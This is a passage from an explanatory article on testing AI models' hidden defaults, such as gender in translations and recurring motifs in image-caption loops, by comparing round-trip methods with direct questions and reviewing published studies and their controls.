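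An older version of Stable Diffusion, 1.4, did not show the same skew toward women. Garcia and colleagues gave it the web captions that came with the PHASE photographs and labelled 100 of its images by hand. Where the caption was neutral, 47.4% of the images showed men and 35.5% showed women. Those percentages fit 36 men and 27 women among 76 images, and a gap that small could be due to chance. The two studies also used captions about different subjects, so they can't show by themselves that the default reversed between versions. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that all image generators, including newer ones, skew toward women.

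### A hundred loops

A single loop shows which details a generator supplies for a given caption, but longer chains can replace the whole scene. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, started with 100 prompts of up to 30 words, which a search program had chosen to differ as much as possible in meaning. Stable Diffusion XL drew each scene and LLaVA described it in at most 50 words. The researchers ran every prompt for 100 steps at each of seven caption temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, making 700 runs.

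One prompt described a prime minister working on a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes the starting prompts as quickly "forgotten", and the measurements support this. Hintze and colleagues measured the distance between texts on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and unrelated texts score near 1. The starting prompts were on average 0.90 apart, and after 100 steps each caption was 0.85 to 0.87 from its own starting prompt. The final captions were therefore almost as far from their own starting prompts as different starting prompts were from each other. Higher temperatures made each step more variable but did not prevent the drift.

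The final captions fell into 12 groups:

- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- homes and food
- palaces
- villages and countryside
- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

The number 12 is a rough estimate. It comes from k-means clustering, which divides any collection into as many groups as the researcher requests. Hintze and colleagues chose the point where adding more groups stopped improving the fit by much. This method gave between 14 and 20 groups for the 100 captions at a single temperature, but only 12 for all 700 together. They take this as a sign that chains at different temperatures share the same endpoints. The lower count also shows how rough the method is, since the full collection can't contain fewer kinds of scene than one of its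 parts.

Some of the groups are also very broad. "Homes and food" could cover many different pictures, so the study's description of the results as "nearly identical" is too strong. But the final images do repeat some specific scenes, including bridges, lonely trees and rooms with three tall windows. A simple way to measure the convergence would be to compare the average distance between the final captions with the distance of 0.90 between the starting prompts.

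### Sudden changes in longer runs

A hundred steps may not be enough to show where the chains end up. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that the team extended some runs to 1,000 steps. The images became consistent after about 100 steps, but some chains suddenly switched to a different motif several hundred steps later. Hintze said it was unclear whether some motifs were more stable than others.

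These switches suggest that chains stay at a motif for a long time before moving on. If so, the 700 final images show the chains at only one point, and the share of lighthouses among them may differ from the share of time a chain would spend on lighthouses in the long run. Estimating that long-run share would require many long runs and a count of how often chains move from each motif to each of the others. The team looked at long runs only informally.

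### Training data, captions or the loop?

Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training data, because the models learned from the kinds of pictures people like to take. The explanation is plausible for cathedrals and dramatic landscapes, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would require comparing generators trained on different collections of images to see whether their motifs differed.

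Hintze and colleagues paired four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair 40 times. The chains still converged on similar groups of images, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from step to step, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%.

The percentages measure the speed of change, so they don't show that the captioning model determines the motifs. Two chains can reach the same lighthouse at different speeds. The measure also compares captions with captions, so a model that repeats the same phrases will seem to drift less whatever the pictures show. About 85% of the variation remained between runs of the same pair of models. The range of models was also fairly narrow. Three of the four captioning models were LLaVA or close relatives of it, and one of the generators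 was a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL.

The caption prompt, which the swaps left unchanged, is an obvious possible cause of the drama in the images. It called for a description in "vivid, artistic terms". A captioning model following that instruction might well describe grey clouds as a gathering storm, which the generator would then draw. After a few steps, an ordinary lighthouse could become one of the stormy lighthouses in the results. Rerunning the chains with a request for a plain list of objects would show how much of the drama comes from that wording.

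The loop may also favour scenes that are easy to put into words. "A lighthouse in a storm" gives the generator nearly everything it needs to draw another lighthouse in a storm. A worried politician with a stack of papers is harder to preserve, because no picture can show what the peace deal involves and a short caption will lose much of his expression. A scene that survives the loop may therefore be one that the generator rarely draws unprompted, just as a paraphrase chain can settle on wording that a model seldom writes from scratch. One could test this by giving the generator hundreds of vague prompts, such as "a picture", and counting how many of the images show lighthouses.

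Comparing these chains with ones that use no words would help separate the effect of captions from that of repeated copying. *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024) does this with much simpler pictures. In one set of chains, GPT-4 copied a grid of 49 red and white squares directly. In the other, it alternated between describing the grid in words and rebuilding it from the description. Each set had 100 chains of ten steps, and people did the same tasks in matching chains.

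### Starting from words or from a picture

Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How to Ask*, argue that loops behave differently depending on whether they start from text or an image. When they started with the text "a happy day", the images changed from a wedding photoshoot to a walk in a garden. Both scenes fit the text, because a short text leaves many details open and the generator can keep adding new ones. When they started from an image, 20 loops stayed close to it. They attribute this to the picture specifying far more detail than a short text, which constrains later steps.

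That can't be the whole explanation, because after the first caption, an ordinary loop knows only what that caption says about the starting picture. From then on, it repeats the same two steps as a loop that started from text. But Diesendruck and colleagues designed their method to improve captions, and it compares each new image with the starting picture and corrects the caption. These corrections give the loop new information about the starting picture at every step, which would keep its images close to that picture.

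In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran loops that started from text and loops that started from an image on seven systems, without corrections. Both kinds drifted. In a text-first loop, a red pickup truck became a semi-truck. In an image-first loop, a group of people grew larger and a ball appeared.

Their examples also show which details tend to get lost. A chain that began with "a suitcase left of a banana" no longer had a convincing suitcase by the fifth step and had many bananas by the seventh. In other examples, four clocks became a large number of clocks, an empty road gained a city, a baseball bat turned into a spoon, and a brown bus turned yellow. The yellow bus looks most like a default, since American school buses are usually yellow. The extra bananas and clocks may instead reflect trouble with counting.

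The BAGEL system kept the meaning over many steps, while Vila-u and Janus lost it quickly despite doing well on single-step tests. Mollah and colleagues compared each chain only with its own start, as in the translation chains, so their scores are not evidence of an attractor.

A test of defaults that starts from a picture has a known original, so the tester can check whether each man came back as a man. That check made it possible to estimate the rates for sports and dance above. Starting from text is more direct, because the tester can leave a detail out instead of relying on a caption to drop it. Dogan and colleagues also ran a few loops from prompts such as "a person feeling happy", with five steps for each of seven emotions. The people in the images were mostly young, female and light-skinned, which agrees with the main results. But the five images in a chain are not independent samples,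 because a caption can pass on clues about the person in the previous picture.

### Do surviving pairs belong together?

Some researchers use image loops to study which things a system associates. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) combined two everyday concepts in one picture and tracked how long both remained. A cow and a can of Coke lasted well, but in other pairs a cow became a pig or a cherry became a balloon. The idea is that a system will keep combinations it has learned well and break up or replace the others.

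In the main test, GPT-4o described the images and DALL-E 3 drew them. Each of 400 pairs went through three separate games of five rounds, and a language model checked every caption for both concepts. The score for a pair is

F = captions that mention both concepts / (3 games × 5 rounds)

A pair has an F of 1 if it appeared in all 15 captions and 0.8 if it appeared in 12. Of the 400 pairs, 246 were missing from at least one caption. Zhao and colleagues interpret F as the strength of the connection between the two concepts.

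But concepts also disappeared when there was nothing to connect them to. A single concept broke in 26.4% of games, and two copies of the same concept broke in 24.4%. This fragility could account for all the broken pairs. If each concept survives 73.6% of games independently of its partner, both survive in

0.736 × 0.736 ≈ 54%

of games, so 46% of games end with a broken pair. Each pair had three chances to break. If the same pairs failed every time, 46% of pairs would break at least once. If each game were independent of the others, the figure would be

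1 − 0.54³ ≈ 84%

The observed figure, 246 out of 400, is 61.5%, well inside that range. The total therefore gives no reason to think that pairing two concepts made either of them less likely to survive. (This takes the 26.4% as the rate for one game, as the description of the test suggests. If it covered three games, the expected figure would be 46% and pairing would seem to do some harm.)

Some pairs may still have strong or weak connections, but we can't identify them from F without a baseline. Suppose a cherry on its own survives in half the captions, and a balloon on its own survives in all of them. If the two had no effect on each other, we would expect them to score 0.5 together. A better measure would divide F by the score expected from the two concepts separately. Values above 1 would suggest that they help each other survive.

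The starting descriptions are another problem. The language model that wrote them was told to put concepts of very different sizes side by side and to give other pairs whatever scene suited them best. Some pairs therefore began in a more natural arrangement, which could help them survive the round trip regardless of what the image system had learned about them.

Zhao and colleagues argue that F measures something deeper than ordinary similarity, because it had almost no correlation with the two concepts' similarity in meaning (0.05) or appearance (−0.18). They calculated these correlations only for the 246 pairs that broke, leaving out the 154 most durable. Removing one end of a scale usually weakens a correlation, so similarity may matter more than it appears to here.

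They also asked reasoning models to explain the results. The suggested explanation for the cow and the Coke was that cows appear on milk cartons and shops sell milk near soft drinks. One could invent a similar link for almost any pair. A simpler possibility is that a cow and a can with a famous logo are both easy to recognise and name.

A detail can also disappear because a system can't describe it. *Modal Aphasia* reports that leading systems can reproduce famous film posters almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when asked to describe them. In an image loop, the same weakness would remove a detail at the caption step even if the system had a strong visual memory of it.

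The best evidence for Zhao and colleagues' view is that different systems tended to keep the same pairs. They repeated the test with systems from StepFun and Qwen, and the correlations between the three sets of scores were 0.51, 0.48 and 0.50. With only three games per pair, chance will have lowered these figures, so the real agreement is probably stronger. But difficulty with individual concepts could also produce agreement, without shared associations. If cherries are hard to draw or easy to misdescribe in every system, every pair with a cherry will score low in all three. Dividing each score by its single-concept baseline and recalculating the correlations would show how much agreement about the pairs remains.

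## Do round trips and direct questions give the same answer?

All the tests so far infer a model's defaults from what it fills in. A tester could also use direct elicitation, which means asking a model outright for its belief, its probabilities or its choice. The table shows four ways to do this for the software engineer whose pronoun DeepL had to supply.

| Method | Sample prompt | What comes back |
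|---|---|---|
| Ask for a distribution | "Give the probability that a software engineer is a man, and that a software engineer is a woman." | two numbers |
| Force a choice | "Which name goes better with 'software engineer', Ben or Julia? Answer with one name." | a name |
| Read the next word's probabilities | "The software engineer closed the laptop, and then" | a probability for every possible next word |
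| Ask what the model would assume | "If a message mentions a software engineer without giving a gender, which gender would you assume?" | a description in words |

These four prompts test different things. The first is about engineers, the second is about names, the third only has the model continue a text, and the fourth has it describe its own behaviour. A model could answer "20% women", choose Ben, continue with "he" and reply that it would assume nothing. Only the last answer would clearly conflict with the others.

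Reading the probabilities avoids sampling noise, because a single call returns the whole distribution. If "he" has a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.05 and "they" 0.10, then "he" makes up 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67% of the three. But many commercial services hide these numbers, and the pronoun may not be the next word. A forced choice works with any model, but a single answer can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

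### Stories as a middle case

A tester can also ask the model for a story and see which details it adds without being asked, as it does in a round trip. As with a direct question, though, there is no original to compare those details with.

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) asked three small open models for realistic stories of at most ten sentences. Each prompt named one or two characters and one of 87 places, such as a school. The characters' names and descriptions signalled a gender, race or religion. Each version of the two-character prompt produced 29,580 stories.

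Another model then listed each character's main traits, split compound traits and merged those with similar meanings. For a trait Y and a group A, Pan and colleagues calculated

S = (n_A − n_min) / N_A

Here N_A is the number of trait lists for group A, n_A is how many of them contain Y, and n_min is the lowest such count among the other groups. They kept a trait if S was above zero and the differences between groups were statistically significant. They then removed traits that belong to a group by definition.

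This rule makes the totals for race and religion hard to interpret. Suppose there are equally many stories about each of four racial groups, and a trait appears in 30, 29 and 28 stories about the first three and in 10 about the fourth. The differences are significant and the first three counts are all above the lowest, so the trait is recorded as a "bias association" for all three groups, whereas with only two genders it could be recorded for at most one.

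The instructions about tone had a large effect. Without them, the two-character stories from Llama 3.2 3B were mostly cheerful and cooperative, and yielded 277 associations for women and 167 for men. When the prompt asked for difficulties and conflict, the counts rose to 524 and 329, and traits such as "struggles to communicate" became much more common for Asian characters. A tester who read only the cheerful stories would miss these changes, although that prompt did ask for trouble of some kind.

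Stories are most useful for finding defaults that nobody thought to ask about. For example, Pan and colleagues found an association between Black characters and entrepreneurship, which a list of familiar stereotypes would probably leave out.

Their results aren't directly comparable with the pronoun tests, however. Their prompts gave the identity and the model supplied the traits, whereas in a trip through Finnish the sentence gives the activity and the model supplies the gender. Suppose a model makes women "determined" twice as often as men, but only 20% of its characters are women when the prompt leaves gender open. The chance that a determined character is a woman is then

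(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 33%

so the model would still usually write "he" for a determined person. To compare stories with round trips, a tester should ask for a story about "a software engineer" and count the genders.

### Models that pass the direct test

People may hide their views on sensitive subjects, or not know them, so psychologists developed indirect tests. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words when, for example, "career" shares a response key with men's names and when it shares one with women's names. Models have no comparable reaction times, so researchers have adapted the idea to written answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of this work, divides the tests by whether they use word associations, generated text or decisions.

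*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with existing tests of open bias. On questions the text couldn't settle, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

They then gave models a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and told them to write one label after each word. The score is

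bias = (share of "boy" words that are sciences) + (share of "girl" words that are humanities) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one answer, GPT-4 put "boy" after five of seven sciences and "girl" after five of seven humanities, and did the reverse for the other four subjects, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In another answer, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1. Across eight models, the average score was significantly biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

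The two kinds of result are compatible because the first test offers "not enough information" as an answer, while the second has no neutral option. A model given two labels and two obvious groups of words may also treat the task as a sorting puzzle, so a score of 1 shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one. However, this doesn't explain why the preference nearly always followed the stereotype.

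The format of the question also affected decisions. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a woman and a man and assign one to each of two tasks, the assignments tended to follow stereotypes. GPT-4 showed less bias when it answered separate yes-or-no questions about one person. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

Newer models have narrowed this gap in some cases. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

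| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the same model ran with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, which may differ in ways besides reasoning.

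Apsel and Jones also tried words with no social meaning. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually appears near words for bad things, and "restore" near words for good ones. The models as a group associated such words with unpleasant and pleasant terms respectively, and reasoning made no significant difference. This suggests that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply its training on sensitive subjects, because a general weakening of learned associations should have affected these words too. If so, round trips and direct questions should disagree more about race and gender than about subjects like cake baking times.

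### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

Sensitive subjects aren't the only source of disagreement. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, compared what a model states with how it predicts, mostly on medical questions. They used linear models, in which each feature of a patient has a weight:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A positive weight on earlier infections, for instance, means that patients with more of them are likelier to have another.

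To get the stated prior, they asked the language model for its best guess of each weight's mean and standard deviation. They repeated this with 100 versions of the task description and combined the answers into one distribution. This is the first of the four direct methods, applied to a number instead of a gender.

Capstick and colleagues estimated the prior in use by giving the model invented patients and asking it to predict the outcome as a linear model would, without showing it any real cases. They then found the weights that best fitted its predictions. Suppose a model's stated weight on earlier infections is about 0.8, but its predictions rise by only 0.1 for each extra unit. The weight in use is then 0.1. They did this five times for each description, with 25 invented patients each time.

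They measured the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo with the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1:

| Task | Gap between stated prior and prior in use |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |

The weights the model used to predict were often centred near zero, as if the features hardly mattered. Capstick and colleagues consider whether the stated prior misrepresents the model's knowledge, but they favour the explanation that the model has the knowledge and fails to use it when predicting.

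Part of the gap may come from the method. A stated prior includes the model's uncertainty, but a model that always predicts with its best guess will show none. On the usual definition of the energy statistic, if the stated prior is a bell curve and every prediction uses exactly its mean, the gap is

1 − √2 / 2 ≈ 0.29

even though the model is using what it stated. Three of the five gaps are above this figure, and a best-guess habit wouldn't move the weights towards zero, so it can't be the whole explanation. But 0.15 or 0.18 is weak evidence that a model holds two different beliefs.

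The stated priors were also more useful. Capstick and colleagues tested them on data about urinary infections in 78 people with dementia. The data were private, so they could not have been in the models' training text. A linear model that started from the stated priors became accurate more than six months earlier in the study than one that started from an uninformative prior. The prior in use was not reliably better than an uninformative one across the tasks. So a direct question can be the better way to find out what a model knows, even when it predicts the model's behavior less well.

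### Knowing that neutral wording is needed

*AutoElicit* compares answers from separate prompts. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had models make a judgment and act on it in the same answer. Their benchmark, mGeNTE, has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half the sentences give a person's gender and half do not.

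Five open models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it to match the label. A sentence about "pensioners", for example, needs a neutral translation such as "le persone pensionate" (roughly "pensioned people") rather than the usual Italian "i pensionati", which is masculine.

The models labelled the sentences well, with average scores from 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1. But they often gave neutral translations for fewer than half of the sentences they had labelled neutral. Only Qwen 2.5 72B, in Spanish and German, and Phi 4, in German, were much more consistent. When the models labelled a sentence gendered, the translation almost always matched.

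This may not reflect a hidden bias towards the masculine, because neutral wording is hard to write in these languages and often has no standard phrase. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three versions were identical only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language. The scoring was also strict, since one gendered reference to a person made the whole translation count as gendered. Adding detailed guidelines to the prompt helped, especially for larger models, which suggests that lack of skill was part of the problem.

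The label may also reflect less understanding than its accuracy implies. Savoldi and colleagues traced which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen's output. Its labels depended mainly on the task definition and, for gendered sentences, on words such as "he" and "her". Qwen seems to have answered "neutral" when a sentence had no such words. The label had about as much influence on gendered translations as on neutral ones, so it did little to steer the wording that followed.

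### Has anyone compared the two on the same items?

No published study appears to have tested the same models and items with both a full round trip and a direct question. The nearest is the colour experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who also asked GPT-4 directly for the colour of each thing. The table compares those answers with the ones from the chain in which GPT-4 filled in a hidden number.

| | Distance from people's colours, direct request | Distance, filling-in chain |
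|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The averages are 0.96 and 0.95, so neither method has a real advantage. The chain came closer for four things, and the direct request came closer for one, by a wide margin. More importantly, both methods were scored against people's colours. If GPT-4 represents a lemon's colour differently from the way people do, a method that captured that representation perfectly would score badly.

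A direct comparison would be easy to run. A tester could take the Finnish sentences from the software-engineer test and have a model translate each one into English 100 times. In separate sessions, the tester would show the model each sentence and ask for the probability that "hän" refers to a woman. Both measures would then use the same evidence, including any residual cues.

### Why the answers may differ

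If the two measures disagreed, there would be at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different check.

The first possible cause of disagreement is training on how to answer sensitive questions. Developers teach models to reject a question such as whether men are better leaders, but may not have taught them how to choose a pronoun in a translation. A tester can check for this by including details that nobody finds sensitive, such as whether an unspecified pet is a cat or a dog. If the disagreement appears only for gender and race, training is the likely cause.

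The two answers can also differ because of poor self-knowledge. A model's description of what it would assume is itself generated text, and it may not match what the model does elsewhere. GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias in its own decisions when Bai and colleagues asked it to check them. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses a related design, in which a model takes an indirect test and then reflects on its own answers, so that both measures concern the same social groups. For round trips, a tester could ask the model to predict how often it will write "he" for a given sentence, and then count how often it does.

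Round trips and direct questions may also measure different things. If a model states that 20% of engineers are women but always translates "hän" as "he", both results may reflect the same belief, provided the model picks the most likely pronoun each time. The model may also be using "he" as a generic pronoun. Asking about the particular sentence and sampling at a temperature of 1 remove some of these differences.

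Finally, there is noise. If a model writes "he" 80% of the time, a count from 100 trials has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points

and the difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 5.7 points. A gap of less than 11 points could easily be chance. Direct questions have a further source of noise in their wording, which is why Capstick and colleagues used 100 versions of theirs.

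### Letting a third task decide

Translation is one behaviour, shaped by its own instructions and conventions, and different behaviours can imply different priors. We therefore can't assume that the indirect answer is what the model "really" believes, even if the direct answer looks like a polite cover. Neither is true by definition, and the better measure is the one that predicts what the model does on a third task.

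Bai and colleagues compared word associations with decisions. Each one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Word associations also predicted decisions better than a measure based on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

The result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. Matching Ben with "management" in the first task could have led it to give him the management workshop in the second. The decisions were also designed to mirror the associations, as the paper acknowledges. The gene experiment by Zhu and Griffiths had a similar weakness, since its new questions reused the story from the chains. A good third task should run in a fresh session and resemble neither measure too closely.

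In this example with invented numbers, a tester measures the share of women that a model supplies for four occupations, first with a direct question and then with a round trip. The tester then tries two other tasks, writing short stories and rewriting messages that don't specify gender.

| Occupation | Direct answer | Round trip | Stories | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
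| Teacher | 74% | 70% | 85% | 64% |
| Software engineer | 20% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Plumber | 3% | 0% | 10% | 1% |

The direct question predicts the stories better than the round trip does. The direct answers are off by 4, 11, 20 and 7 points, an average of 10.5, while the round trip is off by 3, 15, 35 and 10, an average of about 16.

For the rewritten messages, the order reverses, with average errors of about 8 points for the direct answers and 3 for the round trip. Such a result would make sense, because rewriting a message is a lot like translating one, while a model writing fiction may vary its characters. Both measures are much more accurate than guessing 50% for every occupation, which is off by 32 points for the stories and 38 for the messages. Real employment figures would be a tougher baseline, since a measure that is no more accurate than they are reveals little about this particular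 model.

So perhaps neither measure is better overall. A tester who cares about a particular use should choose a third task close to that use, and choose it before seeing which measure it favours.

### What each method costs

For each prior, the 100 chains of 12 steps that Zhu and Griffiths ran took 1,200 calls to the model. Other methods usually need far fewer:

| Method | Calls for one question |
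|---|---|
| Reading the next word's probabilities | 1 for each wording |
| Asking for a distribution with 100 wordings | 100 |
| One round trip, reconstructed 100 times | 101 |
| 100 chains of 12 steps | 1,200 |

The round trip needs 101 calls because the tester can make the intermediate once and reuse it. The 1,200 calls in the chains yield only 100 final answers, so a share of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. With 1,200 independent answers, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. A tester can reduce the chains' error somewhat by also counting earlier steps after a chain has settled, but neighbouring steps may resemble each other. Starting from several seeds, as Cui and Yu recommend, takes more calls if each seed needs its own 100 chains.

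At current prices, most models can produce 1,200 short answers cheaply, so cost matters mainly when a tester has hundreds of questions or uses a model that reasons at length.

For facts about the world, such as typical lifespans or the weight of a medical risk factor, asking for a distribution is the natural first choice. It takes little effort, and the *AutoElicit* results suggest that a model may state more information than it uses. Next-word probabilities are better for small preferences between specific words, if the service provides them. Forced choices are useful for ranking associations when a model avoids open questions, but not for measuring their strength. Asking a model what it would assume mostly shows how it will describe itself to users, which is useful if they are likely to ask.

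A round trip is better than a direct question when the real use is translation, summary or rewriting (the use that *ProText* tested), or when the subject is so sensitive that a model has probably learned a standard reply. Chains are worth the extra steps when the tester can't remove the evidence from the intermediate but can redraw it at each step with known probabilities, as with ages and lifespans. When nobody knows which default to look for, a few thousand stories are a better starting point than any list of questions.

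## When can a round-trip result be trusted?

A round trip can produce "he" for several reasons besides a default. The summary may have introduced the gender, a clue to the gender may have survived in the summary, the expanding model may have made a mistake, or a hidden filter may have changed the output. A good test controls for each of these.

The example starts with 200 short messages about someone at work. Each message has a "she" version and a "he" version that are otherwise identical. One model summarises each message without stating the person's gender, another expands the summary into a full message, and the tester counts the pronouns.

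### Which step caused the change?

With only one model at each step, nobody can tell which of them introduced a change. The solution is to cross the steps. At least two models write summaries, at least two others expand them, and every expanding model works from every summary. People also summarise the same messages, so that some intermediates owe nothing to a model. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

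| Summary written by | "He" when model P expands | "He" when model Q expands |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 60% |
| Model B | 79% | 58% |
| People | 80% | 59% |

The share of "he" depends on which model expands the summary and barely on which model wrote it, so the gap of about 20 points comes from the expanding step. If the share varied with the summarizing model instead, the difference would come from the summaries, as when Gemma's summaries of care notes made men sound more disabled than women. A high share for only one pairing of models would suggest an interaction between the two, perhaps because the expanding model responds to habits in the other's writing.

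Crossing explains why cells differ but not why their results are similar. If every cell were 80%, the reason might be that both expanding models have the same default or that every summary contains the same clue.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, varied the models at both steps but did not test every combination. Five models summarised 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model, Qwen3, tried to recover each speaker's positions and arguments from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Summaries by every model except GPT-5 tended to neglect people who spoke in the middle of a debate.

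That finding depends on Qwen3 reading the summaries correctly. As a check, four models reconstructed the same 147 speeches from seven summaries, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. Three experts also examined what Qwen3 had extracted for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate.

These checks are reassuring, but scores that correlate can still differ substantially. The correlation doesn't change if one model scores every speech 0.1 lower than another, and at 0.74 the two sets of scores share only about 55% of their variation. Much of the agreement could also come from speakers the summaries leave out, since every model should score their speeches near zero. Repeating the main comparison, between early and middle speakers, with each of the four models would be more convincing.

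Cunningham and colleagues wanted the reconstructing model to add nothing, so they treated agreement between reconstructing models as a good sign. A test of defaults measures what the model adds, so disagreement may show that the models' defaults differ.

Human-made intermediates have faults too. The same study had models summarise each debate from the original speeches and again from the Parliament's official English translations. The researchers expected the translations to remove the disadvantage for speakers of less common languages, but it remained. The translators may have lost details, since they often worked through a third language, or the similarity measure may work badly for those languages. Comparing each official translation directly with the original speech would show how much of the disadvantage arises before a model summarises anything.

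*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) provides between 1,250 and 1,850 examples for each of the genderless languages Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. People translated the sentences into English, with feminine, masculine and neutral versions. A tester could use the original sentences as intermediates to avoid any bias from a machine's first translation.

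### Does the intermediate give the answer away?

Summaries of the "she" and "he" versions will rarely match word for word, even if neither mentions gender. The tester therefore needs a separate judge, a person or a model, who reads only the summary and guesses the original pronoun. Because every message has both versions, a judge who always guesses "she" for nurses and "he" for plumbers will be right exactly half the time. A success rate reliably above 50% means the summaries still contain cues to the original pronoun.

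A weak cue may not matter much. Suppose the expanding model has a prior of 0.2 for "she", samples from its posterior, and reads the cue as well as the judge does. The model would then write "she" this often:

| How often the judge is right | Original said "she" | Original said "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 22% | 19% |
| 75% | 34% | 16% |
| 90% | 63% | 9% |

At 60%, the leak barely affects the result. At 90%, the test mostly measures how well the model reads the cue.

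*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) used a similar test. The researchers masked the gender words in captions, trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words, and compared the results for captions written by people and by models. Because people use a wider vocabulary, they also masked any words in the human captions that the models never used. By this measure, a captioning system designed to reduce gender bias had amplified it.

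Removing the obvious words is often not enough. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers gave every letter female names and pronouns, and models still guessed applicants' gender correctly 63% of the time. After the researchers also masked the most revealing words, the models were right 60% of the time. Some of this accuracy may reflect unequal numbers of men and women, since a score that weights both genders equally was only 57% before the masking. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found gender cues in German résumés written by language models, even in neutral words such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker).

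A judge's failure to guess proves little unless the judge can detect cues known to be present. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested detection by adding cues to anonymised résumés in stages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, models scored 0.47 for gender with no cues, 0.77 when the résumé listed languages and activities, and 0.98 when it also listed volunteering and hobbies.

Judges also differ in how well they detect faint cues. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), every model identified people's ethnic or cultural group perfectly from obvious cues in a résumé, but with the faintest cues, success rates ranged from 9% to 69% across models. It therefore helps to use several judges, including the model that will expand the summaries, because the cues that model can detect are the ones that affect the result.

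### Is it a default or a mistake?

The next control is a round trip in which the summary keeps the detail. Suppose a model writes "he" in 85% of messages when the summary doesn't state the person's gender. The tester adds "a woman" to the same summaries and runs them again. If "he" drops to 2%, the model can use the gender when it is stated, so the 85% is good evidence of what the model assumes when it isn't. If "he" drops only to 80%, the model is mostly ignoring the summary, and the test has found an error in reading or writing.

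Errors like this are common in translation systems. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) found that the tested models ignored available gender cues in most cases. It used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the cue. It helps to count a pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right, because a system that always writes "he" will get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

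The same control works for other details. *Lossless Prompt Compression via Dictionary-Encoding and In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a model can fully understand a compressed text but still make small errors when writing it out. In the image loops, captions that kept the words "four clocks" would show whether the extra clocks came from trouble with counting.

### Who decides what counts as recovered?

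In *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) shortened prompts into compact codes, such as "LIS/4d" for four days in Lisbon, and had a model recover the facts. They tried six formats on five prompts. A code using ordinary characters cut the length by 46.5%, and the model recovered 80% of the facts, weighted by importance. A code with emojis cut the length by only 35%, and the model recovered 70%.

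The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the prompts, the codes, the list of facts, the weights and the scoring rule. People who know which facts will count can easily favour them when writing the codes, even unintentionally. The study also used only one model to recover the facts, so it can't show whether emojis are a poor format in general or only for that model.

The scoring rule has another weakness. It compares each recovered fact with the original in four parts and adds up the similarities:

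0.40 × subject + 0.20 × predicate + 0.30 × value + 0.10 × type

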